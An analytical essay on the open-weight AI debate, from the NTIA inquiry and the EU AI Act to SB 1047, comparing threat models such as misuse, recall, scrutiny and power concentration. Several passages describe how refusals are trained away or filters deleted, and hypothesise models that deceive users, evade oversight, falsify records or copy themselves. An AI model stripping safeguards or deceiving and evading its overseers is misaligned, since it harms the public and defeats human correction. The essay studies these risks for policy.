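# The unstated threat models in the fights over open-weight AI, from the NTIA inquiry to SB 1047

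## Why publishing model weights is disputed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, study it and change it. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have published weights. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through a service such as a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model.

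In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers and officials had to decide whether to restrict the publication of model weights. The question came up in the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, in 2023 and early 2024. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also held an inquiry, asking for public comments in February 2024 and reporting in July. California legislators debated the question that same year when they considered the bill SB 1047.

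Supporters and opponents of releasing model weights largely agree on what release does technically. They disagree about which danger matters, and they do not always say which one they have in mind. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) found this even within research on misuse, where earlier studies had looked at different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Much of the argument over open weights rests on unstated threat models, which are accounts of who or what causes a harm, by which route, and what would stop it.

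### What a developer gives up

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with weights, training data and code and no restriction on use. Publishing the weights alone makes a model open-weight, but not open source as programmers use the term. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without their training code and under a restrictive licence.

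Much of the benefit and much of the danger of releasing a model come from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small amount of new data. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning one costs far less, so a hospital can adapt a published model to medical notes, and a university can make one better at handling a minority language. A criminal can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that the developer built in. Safeguards outside the model are even easier to remove. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could remove by deleting one line of code. Adding a dangerous ability that the model lacks is harder, because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and skill.

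Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, or through the fine-tuning that some developers offer in their API. But the developer of a closed model can notice misuse and respond. It can inspect the data that a customer submits for fine-tuning, block an account or add a filter overnight. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that ended the inquiry, found that developers who publish weights give up the ability to control or monitor what users do.

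Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours. In a statement that Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

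Removing copies from hosting sites still does some good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, and NTIA pointed out that the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to work. But a determined person will still keep a copy, so a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can fully recall them afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry one of the defining features of the subject. Their view carries some weight because several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models of its own.

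### Four concerns

Four concerns recur in this dispute. Misuse uplift is how much a model adds to what a malicious person can already do with other tools. Recall is the developer's ability to withdraw, patch or shut down a model after release. Scrutiny is examination of the model by people outside the company that made it. Power concentration is control of capable AI by a few companies or governments. People who worry about misuse or recall tend to oppose release, and people who worry about scrutiny or concentration tend to favour it.

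| Concern | Who causes the harm | Baseline (the alternative to publishing) | Remedy it suggests | Fact that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse uplift | A malicious user | Closed models, search engines and other tools that the same person could use | Test the model with its safeguards stripped, and withhold the weights if it adds dangerous ability | The person could do as much harm without the weights |
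| Recall | A developer that releases a flawed model in good faith, and whoever goes on running it | The same model behind a service that the developer can patch or shut down | Release in stages, or keep the weights closed | Developers hardly ever need to withdraw a model, or users of open models install fixes just as reliably |
| Scrutiny | A developer whose model has faults that outsiders cannot find | A closed model that outsiders can only query through its service | Publish the weights | Outsiders get equally deep access to closed models, or make little use of published weights |
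| Power concentration | The few companies or governments that control capable AI | A market in which everyone else rents AI from them | Publish the weights, and spare small developers costly rules | Published models cost so much to run that the same few firms control them anyway |

Nobody can take back published weights. This is the whole objection for people who want to be able to recall a model, but it appeals to people worried about concentration of power, because the company cannot take the model away from its users either. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

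Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they infer that misuse of these models will come mainly from well-resourced actors. If they are right, releasing the models also gives power mainly to well-resourced actors.

### A flawed release

Suppose a company publishes a language model's weights on 1 March. On 1 April it learns that one odd phrase makes the model drop its refusals and give competent help with breaking into hospital networks. By then people have downloaded the model 100,000 times.

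For someone worried about misuse uplift, the model's hacking skill matters more than the phrase that gets past its refusals. An attacker with the weights could have trained the refusals away on the first day, so the phrase only saves some work. The release did little harm if a closed model or a common hacking tool offers the same help. Otherwise, the company should not have published the weights, even if nobody had ever found the phrase.

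Someone worried that published weights can't be recalled would call the release a mistake regardless of what other tools attackers have. On a closed service, the company could block the phrase for every user at once. With open weights, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but honest users may not and attackers will not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it published that August and that people came to download more than 3 million times a month.

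Whether this case supports the argument that open weights allow more scrutiny depends on who found the trigger phrase. If an outside researcher found it by examining the weights, the release exposed a fault that might have gone unnoticed in a closed model, and other developers can now check their own models for it. If the company's staff found it, publishing the weights contributed nothing. Outsiders noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery even though the model was closed, which slightly weakens the argument for publishing weights. But flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, while a phrase that no ordinary user would type is more likely to be the kind of fault that people need the weights to find.

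Someone worried about power concentration would see a flaw in a published model as an acceptable drawback. A hospital that runs its own copy can repair it, or pay another firm to do so, without waiting for the company that released the model. That person would instead fear the political response, such as a rule that only companies able to recall their models may offer them. Such a rule would limit the market to the few firms that run large services.

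### Misuse, misalignment and rival states

Misuse is harm that people do with a model. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In the worst case, called loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop it.

The risk of misuse is mostly an argument against release, although security teams can run a published model on their own machines to look for holes in their software. The risk of misalignment is an argument both for and against release. If the fault in the invented example were a tendency to deceive users about finished work, the developer could not withdraw the model, but any researcher could look inside it for the cause.

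*Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) assumes that misalignment is the main danger and defends publishing weights because it allows scrutiny. It argues that progress in making models do what people intend will come from hands-on experiment rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and that nearly all such work needs access to the weights or to the model's internal activity. According to the paper, even the largest companies have perhaps 50 people each working on the problem, while universities and hobbyists can supply far more. It also argues that if publication had stopped in 2019 with BERT, an early Google language model, researchers would have lost almost all the recent work on how language models function inside. It concludes that a ban would slow safety research more than progress in general, because people who build products can usually manage with an API.

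The post accepts that open weights will increase misuse, but treats this as a harm that existing law can handle and that will not end humanity. Readers who think AI-assisted pandemics are plausible will not accept this. The post also says its conclusion would reverse if open models moved ahead of the leading companies' models, or if someone released code for agents that can escape their users and survive on the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) put open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, so the first condition has not been met, though three months is a small margin.

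Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 essay *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* weighs the risk of biological attacks against the risk of an AI takeover. He estimated that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. He still thought the benefits were probably larger, though he would not campaign for such releases. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expected open weights to reduce it by helping outside research and raising public awareness of what AI can do.

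Greenblatt acknowledged that his estimate of deaths is rough. He puts COVID's death toll at about 30 million, so an added 0.1 per cent chance per year of a similar pandemic comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year. The higher figure requires about three times that chance or some weight on worse outbreaks. He offered no comparable calculation for the benefit. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and worked with much smaller ones. If so, withholding only the largest models would preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt's view would change once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help.

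Tse and colleagues include loss of control among the dangers for which they set red lines, meaning outcomes no developer should accept. But they leave it off their list of risks that open release amplifies because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This is hard to reconcile with another part of their framework, which lists the ability to game monitoring among the flaws that can spread from a published model to everything built on it. Their reasoning also doesn't address the problem of recalling a published model, which applies to a misaligned model as much as to any other faulty one.

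Another concern in the record is that rival states could use open weights for military or intelligence purposes. This resembles misuse, but a government has its own engineers, so the risk depends on how much the weights add to what it could build unaided. The natural remedy is closer to an export control than to a safety test. In its request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA asked how state actors might use open weights to create security risks, and also how the spread of open models might support US national security. This concern, too, can therefore support arguments for or against publishing weights.

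### Reading a text for its threat model

Five things in a text show which danger its author had in mind: the harm named, the agent who causes it, the baseline, the remedy asked for, and the fact that would change the author's mind. A reader can look for them in every comment, letter and legal draft from the three proceedings. Kapoor and colleagues earlier proposed a similar method for judging marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to that of closed models and existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps, which begin with specifying the threat model and end with setting out the uncertainties and assumptions.

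Some texts, such as Greenblatt's essay, supply all five. NTIA's request for comments does worse. In its opening pages, the agency warned of harms through "affirmative misuse, failures of effective oversight, or lack of clear accountability mechanisms", but didn't specify whose oversight fails, or over whom. When an author is this vague about the harm, the proposed remedy is often the best clue to it. Someone who wants developers to keep a means of shutting a model down has recall in mind, and someone who wants exemptions for small firms is probably thinking of concentration. The clue can mislead, because one remedy may fit several dangers. A shutdown power would appeal both to people afraid of hackers and to people afraid of the model itself.

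Omissions are harder to interpret, because commenters were answering NTIA's questions. NTIA asked about misuse by state and non-state actors, regaining control of released weights, gains in safety, and competition, but not directly about misalignment. In the body of its request, NTIA also quoted the definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which prompted the inquiry, but left out the order's three examples of serious risk. One of those, which NTIA printed in full in its final report, was a model evading human control through deception.

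Commenters could skip questions and raise matters of their own, so a comment that never mentions loss of control is weak evidence of what its author thought of the idea. The author may have considered it fanciful or may have considered it off topic.

Commercial interests also make the arguments harder to assess. Companies that publish models gain when officials worry about concentration, while companies that sell access gain when officials worry about misuse. Z.AI, which publishes models, helped write a framework that leaves loss of control off its list of the risks that open release amplifies. A sceptic may suspect a commercial motive, but the stated reason for the omission is a claim about evidence, so the reader still has to check whether open release makes loss of control more likely.

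## How the question was framed in 2023 and early 2024

Developers had argued about publishing language models since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce disinformation. It released the four versions in stages between February and November of that year and found no evidence of misuse during that time. Kapoor and colleagues, who recount this episode, describe the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as another turning point because pornographic images of real people soon followed. The argument reached the US Senate because of a model that its developer had not offered to the general public.

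### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that it offered to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) cited Vice's claim that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. In a statement that CyberScoop printed, a Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy, saying it let the company "balance responsibility and openness".

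On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Their U.S. Senate letter (2023) is fairly explicit about its threat model. The senators worried that spammers and cybercriminals could use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, and their baseline was a closed model such as ChatGPT. They asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API or a restricted sandbox, and whether it had guidelines on the size or abilities that would make a model unfit for publication.

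They admitted that people had used ChatGPT for malware and phishing too, so their preference for closed models rests mostly on what a company can do after abuse appears. It can adapt a service it runs centrally, they argued, while a published model "will always be available to bad actors". They limited the claim to the present stage of the technology, which suggests that better safeguards for open models might change their minds.

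The two senators also acknowledged arguments against their position, writing that open access lets a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities and that centralising AI could entrench the big technology firms. They named misuse and the difficulty of recalling a released model as concerns, but did not mention loss of control. The charge that people in this dispute never name their concern is therefore wrong about one of its earliest political documents.

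The senators' evidence of uplift was thin. In their main example, a user asks for a note to someone, supposedly from their son, begging for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. But any fraudster can write such a note unaided, so the example shows that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, not that it gave criminals a new ability. The senators only hinted at a better argument, which is that a model can write many such notes in an hour.

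The letter did not visibly change Meta's plans. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* cited a report that the company wanted to license the next version for commercial use. Meta released Llama 2 in July.

### A warning about future models, and a defence of openness

That autumn Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 21 co-authors made a more careful case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought publishing software and AI models had mostly done more good than harm so far, but expected this to stop being true soon for some models, once they could help someone cause serious physical harm or disrupt the basic functions of society.

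Seger and her co-authors worried first about malicious users, and then about flaws that spread when well-meaning people build on a faulty model. They compared publication with structured access, in which a developer lets outsiders use or study a model through a channel it controls. For each benefit of openness they proposed a substitute, such as privileged access for independent auditors or payments to people who report safety faults. They also said that developers could publish models they had earlier withheld if safety methods improved and society became more resilient to AI-enabled attacks.

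Much of the paper concerns an analogy with software. Programmers have long held that publishing code helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can look for holes and repair them. Seger and her co-authors drew on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who had listed the conditions on which this depends:

- whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway
- whether each side can put it to use
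- how many people will work on defences
- whether good fixes exist
- how easily the fixes reach everyone

Ordinary software does well on most of these, since a patch usually closes the hole and automatic updates distribute it. Engineers often cannot find the cause of a fault in a language model, and their repairs tend to be partial. Users may also have a reason to refuse the update, because a safety patch often removes something the model could do before. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator, for instance, will want to keep the old version. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing advanced models will tend to favour attackers.

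They mentioned misalignment but did not build on it. Their list of possible dangers included models that evade monitoring, acquire money and computing power, or copy their own weights elsewhere, but they called these abilities "more speculative" than help with weapons or hacking.

The best-known reply to this kind of caution was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023. Its 1,821 signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs. They argued mainly that greater public access, by allowing more scrutiny, "makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They added that hasty regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. They conceded in one sentence that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them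 badly, but replied that the same is true of proprietary technology.

The statement does poorly on the reading test. Its signatories referred to "society-scale harm" without specifying any, and they gave no fact that would change their view. They may have left these out in order to reach agreement, since they said they held different and sometimes divergent views on how to manage and release open models.

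Still, the two camps did disagree. The signatories' claim about access was a lesson from software that Seger and her co-authors doubted would carry over to AI. Seger's group was also writing about future models, and accepted that existing ones arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, while the signatories wrote about AI in general. Someone could therefore have approved of publishing Llama 2 and agreed with Seger about its successors.

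### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which introduced a legal category called the dual-use foundation model. To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

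The phrase about easy modification includes fine-tuning. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, noted in a commentary (CNAS, 2023) that fine-tuning often costs only a few hundred dollars.

The definition gave three examples of dangerous performance. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

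The weapons example is about misuse by amateurs. The cyber example is also about misuse, but the attacker is unspecified. The control example is ambiguous about who does the evading. The more natural reading is that the model deceives the people in charge of it, though the example could also cover a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. On the first reading, the White House had listed loss of control alongside bioweapons before the inquiry into open weights began.

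Section 4.6 of the order set up that inquiry. It required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to ask companies, academics, civil society and others about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The questions were to cover the models' risks, benefits and other implications, as well as suitable policy. The Secretary then had to report to the President with recommendations.

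President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The NTIA inquiry had already finished by then. Trump's later order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites as its starting point Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which he signed three days after the repeal.

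According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the old order's tasks have returned in similar form in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which created a category of "covered frontier models". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the government will identify these models through classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. Of the three examples from 2023, those tests cover only the cyber one.

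### Six steps for judging misuse

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues tried to make the argument about open weights more precise. At least nine of the 25 authors had signed the Joint Statement, and one worked at Meta, so the group was hardly neutral. But their six-step method, which they adapted from threat analysis in computer security, puts demands on both sides.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the type of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate treatment.
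2. Describe the existing risk. Scam emails, for example, were common before anyone published a language model.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. The analyst shows what open models add once the existing risks and defences are taken into account.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Open models may help here, for instance by finding software bugs before attackers do.
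6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

The paper then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse it identified in the literature on open models.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
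| Malware | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Bioweapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Sexual images made without consent | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

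Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four offered no evidence on marginal risk, the most important step. The score in the malware row covers only what Seger and her co-authors wrote about malware, in a paper that discussed several dangers.

The study of child sexual abuse material met every requirement. It showed that photorealistic computer-generated imagery made up less than 1 per cent of the material on specialist forums, that most of the computer-generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion models, and that people had disabled the watermarks meant to identify it.

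Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research could not establish the marginal risk of open models for most types of misuse, though they added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. They also did two short analyses of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software weaknesses, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models as well. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because open models can learn a particular person's likeness and some run on a phone.

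A risk that has not been established is not necessarily small, and the difference matters for policy. Kapoor and colleagues advised governments to burden open developers only with sufficient justification, which leaves the burden of proof with those who want restrictions. Seger's group would place more of it on the developer, since a harmful release can't be undone. The six-step framework can't settle this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model.

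### How the baseline moves the verdict

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and switching from web search to a closed model can reverse the answer, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital networks. With only a search engine, 1 per cent succeed, causing 10 break-ins. With the weights of a new model whose refusals have been trained away, 5 per cent succeed, causing 50. Compared with web search alone, publishing the weights adds 40 break-ins a year.

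Now suppose the same model is already sold as a closed service. Attackers who get past its safeguards do as well as they would with the weights, and the rest use the search engine. If 75 per cent get past, the service leads to 40 break-ins (5 per cent of 750 people plus 1 per cent of 250), and publishing the weights adds 10. If 10 per cent get past, the service leads to 14 break-ins, and publishing the weights adds 36.

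| Baseline | Break-ins without publication | Break-ins with publication | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Closed model with weak safeguards | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Closed model with strong safeguards | 14 | 50 | 36 |

An official who would accept at most 20 extra break-ins in return for the benefits of openness would withhold the weights in the first and third cases and publish them in the second, even though the model is the same in all three. If *b* is the share of attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards, publication adds (1 − *b*) times the increase over web search, so publication looks better when the closed model's safeguards are weaker.

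If a leaky closed service will stay on the market regardless, publishing the weights adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues make this point when they warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer. But an official who reviews only the publication considers just 10 of the 40 break-ins that the model causes, and nobody may have reviewed the other 30.

The closed baseline can also change after the decision to release the weights. If the company tightens its safeguards a year later, so that only 10 per cent of attackers get past them, the harm due to the published weights rises from 10 break-ins a year to 36, and by then nobody can withdraw the weights. An estimate of misuse made on the day of release therefore rests on the unstated assumption that the closed developer's safeguards will never improve.

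The choice of baseline also explains some of the disagreement over biological weapons. The study in the table warned that open models could spread access to pandemic pathogens but did not compare them with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from January 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, that made this comparison and found no significant increase in access to the relevant information. Neither result is strong evidence about the models that researchers tested in later trials.

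### Whether the framework could count a misaligned model

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase in societal risk from "intentional misuse". Under this definition, a model that pursues its own goals while a well-meaning hospital uses it adds no marginal risk, because no one is intentionally misusing it.

The paper acknowledged in a footnote that some people had linked open models to existential risk through "speculative AI takeover scenarios", which it would not consider. It did not defend the exclusion further, but the rest of the paper suggests why it was made. The paper reviewed types of misuse that earlier work had tied specifically to open models, and its method came from computer security, where analysis starts with an attacker. It also asked researchers to build realistic threat models, or else to argue that speculative ones yield evidence that applies more widely,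 which leaves room for someone to make the case for considering misalignment.

Calling AI takeover "speculative" is not a fully satisfying reason to leave it out, because the paper includes bioweapons despite finding no evidence of marginal risk in the study it reviewed. The difference may be that a bioweapon has a familiar kind of culprit and a known route to harm, while an AI takeover had neither in early 2024. That distinction is defensible, but the White House had drawn a different one four months earlier.

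Most of the method would still work if its scope changed to cover faults in the model itself. The analyst would name the model as the agent in the first step, then ask how often closed models have the same fault and how well their developers catch it. Web search would no longer serve as a baseline, because a search engine has no goals that could go wrong. The remaining comparison, between the ability to recall a closed model and the outside scrutiny that an open one allows, can also be quantified.

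Suppose a model has a hidden tendency to falsify records. On a closed service, nobody notices for 12 months, and then the developer repairs it for every user at once. With open weights, outside researchers find the fault after 3 months and the developer publishes a corrected version, but 20 per cent of users never install it and run the faulty model for 5 years. The average exposure is 14.4 months per user, so the closed model does better, at 12 months. If only 10 per cent fail to update, the average falls to 8.7 months and the open model does better. These figures are also invented, but they show which facts an analyst would need, and the misuse framework doesn't include those facts.

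The harder cases are faults that nobody has thought to look for. Kapoor and colleagues listed "unknown unknowns" among the framework's limits, and a model that conceals its goals could easily be one of these.

### What NTIA asked

NTIA published its request for comments in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024, the day before the date on the Kapoor paper, and gave the public until 27 March to reply. It had already taken up some of the same ideas, citing an earlier Stanford policy brief by several of the same authors. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* notes that the brief had recommended thinking in terms of marginal risk. NTIA asked how state or non-state actors might exploit open weights, and how those risks compare with the risks of closed models and of other software and information sources. It later included its own version of marginal risk in its report.

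There were nine numbered questions, most of them with several parts:

1. What do "open" and "widely available" mean, and would 10,000 recipients or a million be enough to count?
2. How do the risks of open weights compare with those of weights that stay private?
3. What are the benefits for competition, research, safety, equity and national security?
4. Do other components, such as training data, change the picture when developers publish them too?
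5. Which tests and safeguards work, and can anyone regain control of weights that are already public?
6. What are the legal and business effects?
7. What should governments, companies and hosting sites do?
8. How can anyone plan for unforeseen risks, and is the amount of computation used in training a useful threshold?
9. What else should NTIA consider?

None of the questions was about a model that escapes human control. The one about regaining control comes closest in wording, but NTIA meant recalling copies of the weights. A commenter worried about misalignment could raise it under the general question about risks, the follow-up about which risks were most severe, or the catch-all at the end. A commenter could also reach the topic through the executive order. NTIA said it was using the terms defined in section 3 of the order, and the definition of "dual-use foundation model" there includes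 the example about evading human control that the request left out.

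## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

On 13 March 2024, midway through NTIA's comment period, the European Parliament gave final approval to the EU AI Act. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. It exempts most open-source models from some paperwork, but the most powerful ones must follow the same rules as closed models. Parliament's initial position was stricter, and several people who argued over it stated their concerns fairly plainly.

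### From Parliament's draft to the December deal

Open-source developers began lobbying early. *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper from the code-hosting company GitHub, described how researchers, companies and governments across Europe share AI code and build on each other's work.

Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 gave these developers only part of what they wanted. Members exempted AI components published under a free and open-source licence, unless someone marketed them as part of a high-risk system or another type of system that the Act regulates. They did not extend the exemption to foundation models, their term at the time for general-purpose models. A developer that published its weights would still have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The position did not specify whether those risks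 came from an attacker or a faulty model, or how the harm would occur.

Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future replied that July with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. It asked lawmakers to confirm that developing components together and posting them in public repositories would not make developers subject to the Act, and to set proportionate duties for foundation models. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, which presented the paper, warned that the Act might chill open development by treating volunteers' projects as commercial products. The coalition also worried about concentration, and VentureBeat reported its claim that overly broad obligations would favour closed, proprietary developers.

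EleutherAI, a non-profit group that publishes language models, made the more practical complaint that it did not have all the energy figures Parliament wanted developers to disclose. Some belonged to cloud companies, which treated them as trade secrets.

France, Germany and Italy went further than the coalition. In November 2023 they circulated a paper that called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, made a similar argument in public. He compared foundation models to programming languages and wanted the law to regulate the products that people build with these models.

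On this view, harm comes from a company that sells a bad product. That describes a faulty recruitment tool well. It doesn't describe a criminal who downloads a model very well, since he sells nothing and will ignore product law anyway, and it doesn't describe a misaligned model at all. The French government was also concerned about dependence on foreign firms. Days after the final deal, President Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

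Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the largest models to voluntary codes, and its officials walked out of a technical meeting over the issue on 10 November. Supporters of binding rules argued that small firms that build on a model cannot repair faults inside it, so its developer must carry some of the burden. Seger and her co-authors had raised the same concern about flaws that spread from one model to many products.

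The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. They kept binding duties for every general-purpose model but exempted open-source models from some of them, unless the model posed systemic risk. France held out until 2 February 2024, when all 27 member states endorsed the text. Later that month Mistral launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered some members of Parliament who had heard the case for a European alternative to Big Tech. The argument about concentration may still be right, but the episode is a reason to check it against evidence that doesn't come from Mistral.

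### What the Act exempts

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them, if they are released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, engage in a prohibited practice, or must be transparent with users, as chatbots and deepfake generators must. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exception "surprisingly limited". An open-source program that ranks job applicants, for example, is not exempt because it is high-risk. Legislators have since amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules for recruitment until 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

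For models, the relevant provisions are Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 gives every provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the EU market) four duties:

- to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities
- to give information to companies that build on the model
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content used in training

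Article 53(2) exempts a provider from the documentation and information duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Under Article 54(6), such a provider based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* points out that the copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory.

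The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). SB 1047 set its main threshold ten times higher and added a minimum cost. Under the Act, the provider can contest the classification. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

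Two invented models show how much turns on the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are roughly the same thing as weights and a token is a word or part of one. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 operations,

which is under a fifth of the limit. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the limit. An American company publishes both under a standard open-source licence and charges nothing for them.

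| Duty | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | Yes |
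| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | Yes |

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The Act does not forbid the company from publishing the larger model's weights afterwards.

When the negotiators agreed on this limit, it did not affect the best-known open developers. By the same estimate, training the largest version of Llama 2 had taken about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of 10^25. Meta exceeded the limit in July 2024, a few days before the Act entered into force, with Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25. The Act gave developers two more years to comply for models on the market by August 2025.

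Training compute is easy to estimate before release, while the developer can still act on the result. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, but compute does not measure a model's skill with pathogens or its tendency to deceive.

### The reasons in the recitals

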